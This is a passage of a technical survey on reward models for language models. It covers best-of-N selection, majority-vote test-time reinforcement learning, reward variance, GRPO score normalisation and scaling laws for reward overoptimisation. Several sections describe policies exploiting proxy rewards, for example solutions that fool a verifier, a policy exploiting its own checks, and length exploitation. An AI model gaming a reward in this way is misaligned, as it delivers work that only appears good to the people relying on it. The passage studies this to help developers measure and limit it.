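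Two other methods from 2024 also train a policy to imitate best-of-N selection. BoNBoN combines fine-tuning on the best responses with training on pairs of the best and worst, while variational best-of-N minimises only KL(π ‖ π_BoN). A policy trained by any of these methods will also inherit the reward model's errors, because it learns to write whatever the reward model would have selected.

### Learning from a majority vote

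Selection can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning on the same questions the policy has to answer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which uses neither known answers nor a reward model. The policy writes 64 responses to a question, and a program treats the most common final answer as correct. Each response that gives this answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. GRPO then updates the policy using 32 of the responses, and the process repeats with the updated policy.

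The table shows accuracy before and after this training. AMC is another mathematics competition.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without extended thinking | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
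| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 | not given |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | not given |

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AMC, the trained policy's average accuracy was more than 20 points higher than that of the original model's 16-sample vote. A policy that only learned to repeat its original majority answers could not have exceeded the accuracy of that vote. The researchers attribute the gain to the votes becoming more accurate as the policy improves.

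They also found that 92% of the rewards on AIME were correct at the start, although the vote chose the right answer to only 37% of the questions. This happens because wrong answers are often scattered. Suppose the correct answer is 7, and the policy's ten responses are 3 twice, 7 once and seven different wrong answers. The vote picks 3, but the seven scattered answers still correctly receive 0, so 70% of the rewards are right. A high percentage of correct rewards is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because the only responses rewarded in this example are the two that wrongly answer 3.

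Some of the improvement probably comes from learning to finish an answer properly. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 25.9% on the easiest MATH-500 questions, only slightly better than its 22.3% on the hardest. Training raised these scores to 71.2% and 39.2%, while the average response to the easiest questions fell from 2,339 tokens to 624. The original model may often have reached the 3,072-token limit before finishing, or failed to state its answer in the expected form. This is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, since the DeepSeek model had already learned to reason at length and still gained 17.5 points on AIME.

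### Why a majority vote can make things worse

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula for the ideal RLHF policy to this reward. Responses with the majority answer have a reward of 1, so reweighting multiplies their probability by e^(1/β) relative to all others. If the policy gives the majority answer 40% of the time and β is 1, one full round of reweighting raises this to 64%, a second to 83% and a third to 93%. A real training step makes only part of this change, but it still raises the majority answer's probability, whether that answer is right or wrong.

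In a test with a related reward for confident responses, a small Qwen3 model was trained separately on each of 25 math problems. Training changed whether the model's preferred answer was correct on only three of them.

A model trained with majority-vote rewards on about 17,000 problems at first did as well as one trained on the true answers. Later its accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. This overoptimisation occurred without a learned reward model. Training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings.

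Training stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The researchers suggest that a small set changes the policy's behaviour on those problems without changing it much elsewhere. In one run they chose 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong. The majority answers to these problems stayed mostly wrong throughout training, yet accuracy on AIME and AMC improved. So improvement on a benchmark doesn't show that the training rewards were correct.

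In any majority vote, drawing more samples won't fix a wrong majority. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show that extra samples make only the errors due to chance exponentially rarer.

This training method makes more cautious updates when the vote is split. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 tests, but it can't detect when a confident majority is wrong. Detecting that requires information from outside the vote. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists checking answers with external tools as one remedy, which could supply this information.

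The policy can also check its own answers. A study by He and colleagues tested this on arithmetic puzzles in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Solutions to these puzzles are much easier to check than to find. One small instruction-trained model's accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. In runs with less-trained models, the policy began to exploit its own checks around step 200, but the checks then became more accurate again and performance kept improving.

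Training on test questions also takes far more computation than voting. In the original experiments, the policy generated 64 responses to each AIME question in each of 80 passes, or 5,120 per question. *SelectTTRL* (2026) points out that much of this computation can be wasted on questions the model already answers reliably, and proposes choosing which questions to train on.

### Training on one problem with a computed reward

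When a program can measure the quality of a solution, the reward doesn't have to come from the policy's own votes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on one scientific or engineering problem at a time. For a GPU program, for example, the reward depended on how fast it ran, and incorrect programs got a reward of 0.

The policy made 512 attempts in each of 50 steps, or 25,600 in total. The researchers also ran best-of-25,600 with the original model, which gives an unusually direct comparison between training and selection. Lower numbers are better in every row:

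| Problem | Best human result | Best-of-25,600 | Training on the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix program on an H100 GPU (microseconds) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Attention program on an AMD GPU (microseconds) | 1,654 | 2,286 | 1,669 |
| Bound for Erdős's minimum overlap problem | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| Bound for an autocorrelation inequality | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |

Training beat selection on all four tasks. Selection alone improved on the best human bound for the Erdős problem, which concerns splitting a list of whole numbers into two equal groups. On the matrix program, though, none of the original model's 25,600 attempts came close to the best human entry, while the trained model beat it.

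Besides being trained, the policy could start from its earlier solutions, whereas each best-of-N attempt started from scratch. A third system, OpenEvolve, reused earlier solutions without training, using the same model and number of attempts. It reached 1.50719 on the autocorrelation inequality, between the results of the other two methods, but did worse than best-of-N on the Erdős problem. Many of OpenEvolve's responses ran out of space, so comparing it with the trained policy doesn't cleanly show how much training contributed.

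The researchers also changed the training objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but here only the best solution matters, and the policy isn't needed after the run. They therefore gave each attempt a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, much as the ideal RLHF policy does, so that the best attempts had the most influence on the next update.

This costs about $500 per problem, which makes sense for a program that will run constantly in a data centre but not for an everyday question. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) aims to reduce the cost by training only a small model that proposes high-level changes, not the much larger model that writes the solutions.

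## Does a reward model that selects well also train well?

A reward model that selects well does not necessarily train well. Malik and colleagues tested the same reward models in both roles. Excluding three models they had deliberately made bad, the three best at selecting answers trained weaker policies than all 11 others. Benchmarks that rank reward models by accuracy also predict how well the models select answers much better than how well they train policies.

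### The RewardBench 2 experiments

RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues, contains 1,865 prompts. Most come with one correct response and three wrong ones. A reward model earns a point if it scores the correct one highest, so random guessing earns 25%. These prompts cover factual accuracy, following exact instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth group contains prompts with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and tests whether the model scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

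To test selection, the team generated 16 responses to each question from seven other benchmarks using Tülu 3 8B SFT, a model trained only on example responses. Each of 113 reward models then selected the responses it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the responses it selected was 0.87. The team deliberately used a fairly weak model to generate the responses, because stronger models gave so many correct answers that the choice of reward model mattered less.

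To test training, the team ran PPO with 17 of the reward models, starting each run from the same Tülu model. That model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. A version tuned on the same preference data with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, averaged 60.3. The table shows seven of the 17 reward models. Its last two columns average different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared with each other.

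| Starting model for the judge | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu | Tülu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu | Tülu, with labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tülu | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama Instruct | Tülu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

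Nine reward models started from a Tülu model, were trained on data that included the Tülu preferences, and scored at least 49.8 on the benchmark. Their benchmark scores ranged up to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. A reward model had to be decent to train a policy well, but accuracy beyond that level brought almost no gain.

The Llama judges are the exception. The first and sixth rows differ only in the judge's starting model, with the same preference data and training settings. Switching to Llama raised the benchmark score by 5 points and the best-of-16 result by 2.6, but lowered the PPO result by 5.9, leaving the policy barely better than before training. A weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap. Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a pretrained model, so their "lineages" differ only in post-training.

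The best-of-16 results help narrow down the cause, because they show that the Llama judges could already rank responses well when those came from the model that PPO started from. The judges' scores for those responses may have been too close together to train on, or the judges may have made mistakes on the new kinds of response that the policy learned to write. The PPO figures can't distinguish between these explanations because they come from the best checkpoint of each run, so a policy that soon got worse would look much like one that hardly changed.

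Malik and colleagues also attribute the poorer results of judges trained only on Skywork data to a mismatch in prompts. The evidence for this is weaker, because those judges also selected poorly and may have been worse judges overall. The Skywork set has 80,000 preference pairs, compared with Tülu's 270,000. However, a policy trained with the judge in the third row still reached 60.2, even though that judge selected even less well.

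Across the 14 judges that the team hadn't deliberately made bad, the correlation between the best-of-16 and PPO results is about −0.5, but without the three Llama judges it is about +0.4. With so few judges neither number is precise, but the change of sign shows how much the correlation depends on the match between judge and policy. The team advises developers to "take the recipe" of a high-scoring reward model, meaning its data and training method, and apply it to a model from the policy's own lineage instead of downloading the finished judge.

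Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with an earlier benchmark, *RM-Bench*. Reward models that scored higher on it brought larger best-of-N gains in mathematics and code. But the correlation between scores and the results of PPO training was only 0.55, which wasn't statistically significant with four reward models. For the original RewardBench, the correlation was 0.21.

### Order and spread

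One of RM-Bench's examples shows what an accuracy score leaves out. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a version that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". On an accuracy benchmark this counts as a full success, and best-of-2 would return the correct sentence. As a training signal, a difference of 0.01 is close to nothing. (A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66, so best-of-3 would have failed.)

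Suppose a policy gives three responses to a prompt with equal probability. One judge scores them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and another scores them 1, 2 and 3. Both judges select the third response. In training, the push on each response is

push on y = π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

where π(y) is the response's current probability. The push on the third response is 0.033 with the first judge and 0.33 with the second.

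Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a general theory. Their central quantity is the reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the mean score for that prompt, over responses sampled from the policy. They prove that the time training needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least

constant × (reward variance)^(−1/3)

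The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10.

A reward model that ranks every response correctly can therefore still train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. Training can be fast even with a reward model that gets almost every ranking wrong, provided it scores one good response much higher than everything else. For best-of-N, by contrast, a reward model that ranks perfectly is always optimal. The theory also implies that the best reward model for training depends on the policy. A reward model that rewards only one particular response will help a policy that sometimes produces it, but a policy that almost never does will get the same low score nearly every time. Some of these proofs assume that the policy has a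 separate adjustable number for each response, which is not true of real language models.

The researchers tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using a strong reward model in place of the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses from the policy and from other models. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by dividing the true reward's scores by a thousand on half of the prompts.

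| Judge | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, shrunk on half of the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Before measuring the variance, the researchers rescaled each judge's scores to have an overall variance of 1, so a value of 0.630 means that 63% of the variance is between responses to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts, which doesn't help a policy choose between responses.

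Training with the perfectly accurate judge, whose rewards had been shrunk, raised the true reward much more slowly than training with the less accurate judges. Across the six judges, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. In a repeat with a smaller policy, the correlation fell to 0.41 for variance alone but was 0.89 for the average. The negative correlation for accuracy is partly due to the design, which deliberately included a perfectly accurate judge with low variance.

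High variance isn't enough by itself either. When Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several policies, one had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise to match.

This theory could explain why the Llama judges in the RewardBench 2 experiments were good at selecting responses but worked poorly as reward models in training. But RewardBench 2 doesn't report reward variance, so whether variance was the cause is still unknown.

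### Does normalising the scores solve the problem?

Multiplying every score by ten would fix the example with three responses, but it didn't change the pattern in Razin and colleagues' preliminary experiments. When the real differences in score are small, chance differences between samples can hide them, and multiplying the scores enlarges both.

GRPO makes a more targeted adjustment, subtracting the group's mean from each score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 become −1.22, 0 and +1.22, and so do 1, 2 and 3. In a group of two, different scores always become −1 and +1, so training, like selection, depends only on which response scores higher. This division would exactly undo the shrinking of the perfectly accurate reward model's scores. Razin and colleagues tested that model with RLOO, which compares each response with the others in its group but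 doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so their result doesn't show that the reward model would also train poorly under GRPO.

A real judge, however, often gives similar scores because it can't tell the responses apart. Suppose three equally good summaries score 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02 because of trivial differences in wording. After the division, GRPO treats them exactly like responses that scored 1, 2 and 3. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the resulting error in the training signal. This limit is proportional to 1/variance, so if the scores for a prompt have 100 times less variance, the limit is 100 times higher, other things being equal.

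Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* that leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of responses when a learned reward model supplied the scores. Leaving it out made little difference in mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) explains why right-or-wrong rewards are safer. In a group of eight, the standard deviation is 0.33 if one response is right and 0.5 if four are, so dividing by it can change the relative size of updates by a factor of only about 1.5. The paper trains models to recommend items, with a reward based on the share of people who named each item. If one response in a group matches an item that only one person out of 40 named, and the rest match nothing, dividing by the standard deviation gives that response as much credit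 as if all 40 had named the item. In one run the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Another run, which controlled output length, trained normally, so the first run is a worst case. Using a single standard deviation for the whole batch avoids the problem, although dividing within groups still helped in some runs.

If every score in a group is the same, normalisation has no difference to enlarge. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) examines adding artificial failures to a group in which every response is correct. With eight correct responses, one added failure gives each correct response a normalised reward of +0.33, and eight added failures give +0.97. The larger reward adds no information about which response is better, and the paper finds that it doesn't improve performance.

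Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026). Dividing within groups may help a developer whose judge is accurate but gives scores that are close together, while a developer with a noisy judge may do better without it.

### When benchmark accuracy misleads about selection

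Benchmark accuracy can be an unreliable guide even to selection, despite the correlation of 0.87. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, an October 2026 study of judges for images and text, Li, Fan and colleagues found such cases. They built the judges without any human preference labels. They left the parameters of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, unchanged and trained only a small scoring layer on its hidden states. With the 2-billion-parameter version, this layer has just 2,048 parameters.

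The training pairs came from captions on the web. The chosen response was the original caption, and the rejected one was usually an altered copy, for example with "red" changed to "blue" in "two brown horses beside a red fence". The largest of these judges scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark for multimodal judges, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o.

The researchers then trained two judges on different subsets of the altered captions. Their overall scores on the main categories of another benchmark were almost the same, at 59.7% and 60.3%, but their strengths differed. One scored 72.0% at spotting invented details in image descriptions and 63.4% on reasoning, while the other scored 78.4% and 56.8%.

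For best-of-16, two policies answered 500 hard questions about photographs:

| Method of choosing | Accuracy, 2B policy | Accuracy, 8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 67.2% | 64.8% |
| Majority vote | 73.6% | 66.8% |
| Judge built on the 2B model | 74.2% | 77.6% |
| Judge built on the 8B model | 76.2% | 74.0% |
| No training: the answer the 2B model finds most probable | 71.4% | 76.0% |
| Coverage | 94.0% | 88.4% |

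The 8B judge scored slightly higher than the 2B judge on VL-RewardBench, 68.2% to 66.9%, but it was the worse selector for the 8B policy. That policy often repeated the same wrong answer, so a majority vote barely helped and any outside judge was an improvement. On two standard sets of image questions, where agreement between samples was a good sign of correctness, a majority vote beat the trained judge by 1.4 to 3.8 points. A judge's usefulness therefore depended on the policy's mistakes, which a benchmark of other models' responses doesn't measure.

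The researchers next retrained the 2B scoring layer on the policies' own responses. Simple checkers compared answers with known solutions and checked captions for objects that weren't in the picture. This produced 3,462 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect response to the same prompt.

When the retrained judge chose among 16 captions, about 32% of its choices mentioned an absent object, compared with 37% when the policy wrote a single caption by always taking the most probable token and 40% when the earlier 8B judge chose. The improvement over the single caption was 5.1 points, and 4.1 points on captioning prompts kept out of the training pairs. But the retrained judge's score on VL-RewardBench fell to 61.5%. Li and colleagues explain that the benchmark compares other models' responses, while the new pairs contrast the policies' own successes and failures, the comparison that best-of-N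 requires. A similar judge for generated images raised the share that passed an automatic check by 5.4 points over random choice.

The object checker supplied the training labels and also measured the outcome, so the gain on captions may not extend to other kinds of error. The retrained judge also fell short of perfect selection, which would have cut the share of faulty captions to about 8%. On questions with definite answers, it was no better than the earlier 8B judge. Retraining doesn't always lower benchmark accuracy. With a 4-billion-parameter model, retraining the existing scoring layer instead of starting with a new one raised the VL-RewardBench score from 68.0% to 69.0%.

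The study also included a small test of whether better choices make better training data. The researchers used DPO to train the 2B policy on pairs labelled by the checkers, pairs picked by the 8B judge, or random pairs. The share of captions that mentioned an object absent from the image fell from 44.6% to 41.4% with the checkers' pairs, 39.0% with the judge's pairs and 41.2% with random pairs. The judge's pairs seem to have helped most, but that policy also wrote shorter captions, which leave less room for mistakes. Errors as a share of all objects mentioned were lowest with the checkers' pairs. Most of the benefit came from training on the policy's own responses, regardless of how the pairs were chosen.

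### How to test a judge for each use

The most direct test of selection is to have the actual policy write N responses to each of a few hundred prompts with known answers or human ratings, then let the judge choose among them. Random choice is the baseline and coverage is the upper limit. For the 8B policy above, random choice gave 64.8% and coverage was 88.4%, so the 2B judge's 77.6% captured 54% of the available gain. Where answers can match, the comparison should also include a majority vote. The test should use the same N as the finished system, because a larger N gives the judge more chances to pick a response it overrates.

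For training, a developer can measure reward variance as Razin and colleagues did, by sampling 10 responses from the starting policy to each of 500 training prompts. At the speed Lee and colleagues measured for scalar models, scoring all 5,000 responses would take about 2.5 seconds. The developer also needs trusted labels for some pairs of these responses, to check that the judge ranks them correctly. With a generative judge, it helps to score the same response several times. If those scores vary as much as the scores of different responses, much of the reward variance is noise.

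A developer can then use the judges that pass in short training runs and have people or an independent measure evaluate each resulting policy. The judge's own score is not suitable for this evaluation. The measurements made before training describe only the starting policy, so the developer may need to repeat them, or retrain the judge, as the policy changes.

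## How hard can a reward model be pushed before results get worse?

Overoptimisation limits both reinforcement learning and best-of-N. As optimisation continues, the true reward usually rises to a peak and then falls. Where it peaks depends on the size of the reward model, the amount of preference data it was trained on and the optimisation method.

### Measuring the peak

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every response would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

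Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gain in true reward:

best-of-N: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, a measures how fast the true reward rises at first, and b measures how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The team chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000.

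The slope of the best-of-N formula is a − 2bd, so the gain peaks at d = a/(2b). With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. Since the KL divergence of best-of-N is about log N − (N − 1)/N, this corresponds to roughly 1,400 samples.

| Samples | KL divergence (nats) | Gain with b = 0.2 | Gain with b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 1.57 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
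| 100 | 3.62 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

With b at 0.2, 100 samples give 94% of the best possible gain, and drawing 60,000 mostly wastes computation. With b at 0.4, the gain peaks at 12 samples and is gone by 1,400. In the experiments, b fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, so larger reward models could be optimised against further before results got worse.

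For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks where log d = a/b − 1. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, a KL divergence of 20 nats. Best-of-N would need about 1.4 billion samples to reach the same divergence. Real training runs also moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-N did, both before and after the peak. Each training step starts from the policy the last step produced, so without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

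KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard the two methods have pushed a reward model. When Gao and colleagues plotted the true reward against the proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. At first, reinforcement learning required a higher proxy reward to reach the same true reward, but its true reward peaked higher.

Policy size mattered less than expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it performed better to begin with, but both performed best at almost the same KL divergence.

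### Why the true reward falls

If the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the noise makes optimisation less effective but can't make the true reward fall. When the true reward is also normally distributed, with the same variance as the noise, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward on average.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in results to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model may keep giving longer responses higher scores well after the extra length stops helping.

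One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, best-of-N returned "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it returned a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it returned a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, slightly above the sponge's. Most people would prefer the sponge, so the gold model also made errors. The experiment measures how far the proxies differ from the gold model, so it misses cases where both differ from human preferences.

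This pattern also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied DPO and two related methods. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the results with the summaries in the dataset. As the policies moved further from their starting point, their win rate rose and then fell. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, but a simple quadratic in d did about as well. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't remove the decline, so length wasn't the only feature the policies were exploiting.

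### How much optimisation the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found that training reward models on more comparisons gave better results, but they couldn't find a simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved results, but training four times on the same ones didn't.

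Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied a formula in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use, then

gain in true reward ∝ √min(log M, K)

The smaller of log M and K sets the limit. A policy allowed to move only 3 nats can't make full use of 300,000 comparisons, and moving further doesn't help a policy trained on few comparisons.

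For simplicity, the proof assumes that the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of the responses is relevant to any given prompt. Labellers compare M pairs, and the policy uses their choices to pick a relevant response. Two separate arguments put an upper bound on how far the policy can beat the average.

The first argument concerns K. A policy that ignores the labels earns the average reward. A general inequality limits how much an average can change when a distribution moves by K nats, and here it gives, for every positive number t,

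gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives gain ≤ σ√(2K).

The second argument gives a bound in terms of M. The comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so picking one of those yields only the average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM random draws, and the expected value of that best draw is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the average.

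Suppose there are 300,000 comparisons and 0.1% of responses are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons then cover at most about 600 relevant responses, and log 601 is about 6.4. Moving more than 6.4 nats from the starting policy, which takes about 1,600 samples with best-of-N, can't raise the limit further.

Aouad and colleagues also show that the limit can nearly be reached. If labellers compare every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses, the comparisons reveal the set's ranking, and a policy can use that ranking to come within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit when M and K are large. This holds even if the label noise follows the Bradley-Terry model.

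The formula implies that the available gain grows very slowly with more data. Doubling the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 raises √log M from 3.55 to 3.65, or 2.7%. Even a 500-fold increase, from 600 to 300,000, raises it by only 40%. Doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would require 1,000⁴, or a trillion, comparisons.

The researchers advise developers to let K grow in line with log M. Doubling the comparisons adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to K, which for best-of-N means drawing twice as many samples. The advice gives a rate of growth rather than an exact value for K, because the upper limit depends on log(pM) while the construction that nearly reaches it depends on log(p√M). It is also hard to measure p for real prompts.

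To test the formula, the team used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies based on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached at any N.

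| Proxy and labels | Fit of √log M (R²) | Fit of log M | Fit of √M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, no noise | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 4 billion parameters, no noise | 0.972 | under 0.972 | 0.721 |

The results rule out growth in proportion to √M or M. They are weaker evidence for √log M over log M, because the two curves have similar shapes over this range. The difference wasn't statistically significant with the smallest proxy, although the results with larger proxies favoured √log M. The fitted lines also include a constant, so the percentages above are only approximate. The experiment used no human preferences, and instead of training policies with reinforcement learning, the team reweighted the sampled responses using the formula for the ideal RLHF policy.

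The new formula levels off where the older ones turn downwards. The difference comes from the reward model used in the proof, which gives each response the average true reward that the comparisons imply, so a response unlike anything the labellers compared gets an ordinary score. Under the proof's assumptions, optimising against such a model can't lower the expected true reward. A trained neural network, however, may give an unfamiliar response a very high score. Limited data is enough to stop progress, but true reward declines only if the reward model also overrates some responses.

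### Declines at test time

The decline appeared early in work on mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced the GSM8K problem set and trained reward models to predict whether a solution was correct. Using these models to select from 100 solutions helped about as much as making the policy 30 times larger. With a 6-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy improved up to 400 solutions and then fell. The researchers suggested that a larger search was more likely to find "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". They settled on 100 solutions, which gave most of the benefit with modest computation, and also tried letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the answer.

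A reward model can be accurate on average and still fail in this way. Suppose one response in 10,000 is wrong but gets a higher score than any correct response. A test on ordinary samples would probably miss such responses. Best-of-100 returns one 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 returns one 63% of the time.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turned this into a general result. Let ε be the reward model's typical error on the policy's ordinary responses (the root mean square), and let C measure how strongly an ideal policy would have to favour good responses over the starting policy. If the starting policy answers correctly 10% of the time and the ideal policy always does, C is 10. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the ideal policy by at most

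C/N + ε√N

More samples shrink the first term, because a good response is more likely to be among them, but enlarge the second, because the selected response is more likely to be one the reward model scored wrongly. With C at 10 and ε at 0.01, both terms are 0.1 at 100 samples. At 10,000 samples the second term is 1, the entire range of the reward. These are worst-case guarantees, and many reward models do better.

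### Choosing where to stop

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer samples. Khalaf and colleagues compare overoptimisation to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Their method, HedgeTune, searches for the point at which further optimisation stops raising the true reward.

HedgeTune needs a set of responses with both proxy scores and true scores. The true scores could come from people or from a slower and better reward model. HedgeTune converts each proxy score to a percentile and estimates how the average true reward changes with N. It then uses a standard numerical method to find the N at which the slope is zero. The calibration happens once and needs no further access to the policy.

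The method can also tune soft best-of-N, which draws N responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). If three responses score 1, 2 and 3 and λ is 1, their chances are 9%, 24% and 67%. Every response has an equal chance when λ is 0, and soft best-of-N approaches ordinary best-of-N as λ becomes very large.

In an artificial test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, the proxy was perfect except on its top 5% of responses, where higher scores meant lower quality. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-N with the best λ achieved around 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. In more realistic tests with trained proxies, tuning N or λ also avoided the decline in true reward. When a proxy's scores consistently conflicted with the true reward, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

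The true reward usually changes direction at most once as the number of samples, N, grows. Khalaf and colleagues present this as a theorem, which would make the peak easy to find, but it doesn't hold for every reward model. Suppose the only good responses are those between the 50th and 70th percentiles of proxy score and those in the top 0.1%. The chance of returning a good response rises from 20% with one sample to 24% with two, drops to 4% with ten, and reaches 63% with 1,000. A developer should therefore plot true reward over the whole range of N before relying on a single turning point.

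Hedging finds the setting that works best on average, but the best setting may differ between prompts. It also can't identify which of two high-scoring responses has the inflated score.

### Limiting what a high score can do

Huang and colleagues propose a method called inference-time pessimism, which limits how much a high score can raise a response's probability. It multiplies the starting probability of each response by

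weight = max(0, (score − λ) / β)

The developer sets β, and the system calculates the cut-off λ so that the weights average 1. If three equally likely responses score 0, 0.5 and 1, and β is 0.5, then λ is 0 and the weights are 0, 1 and 2. The method returns the best response two-thirds of the time, the middle one a third of the time and the worst one never.

To sample from this distribution, the system first draws N responses to estimate λ. It then considers responses one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

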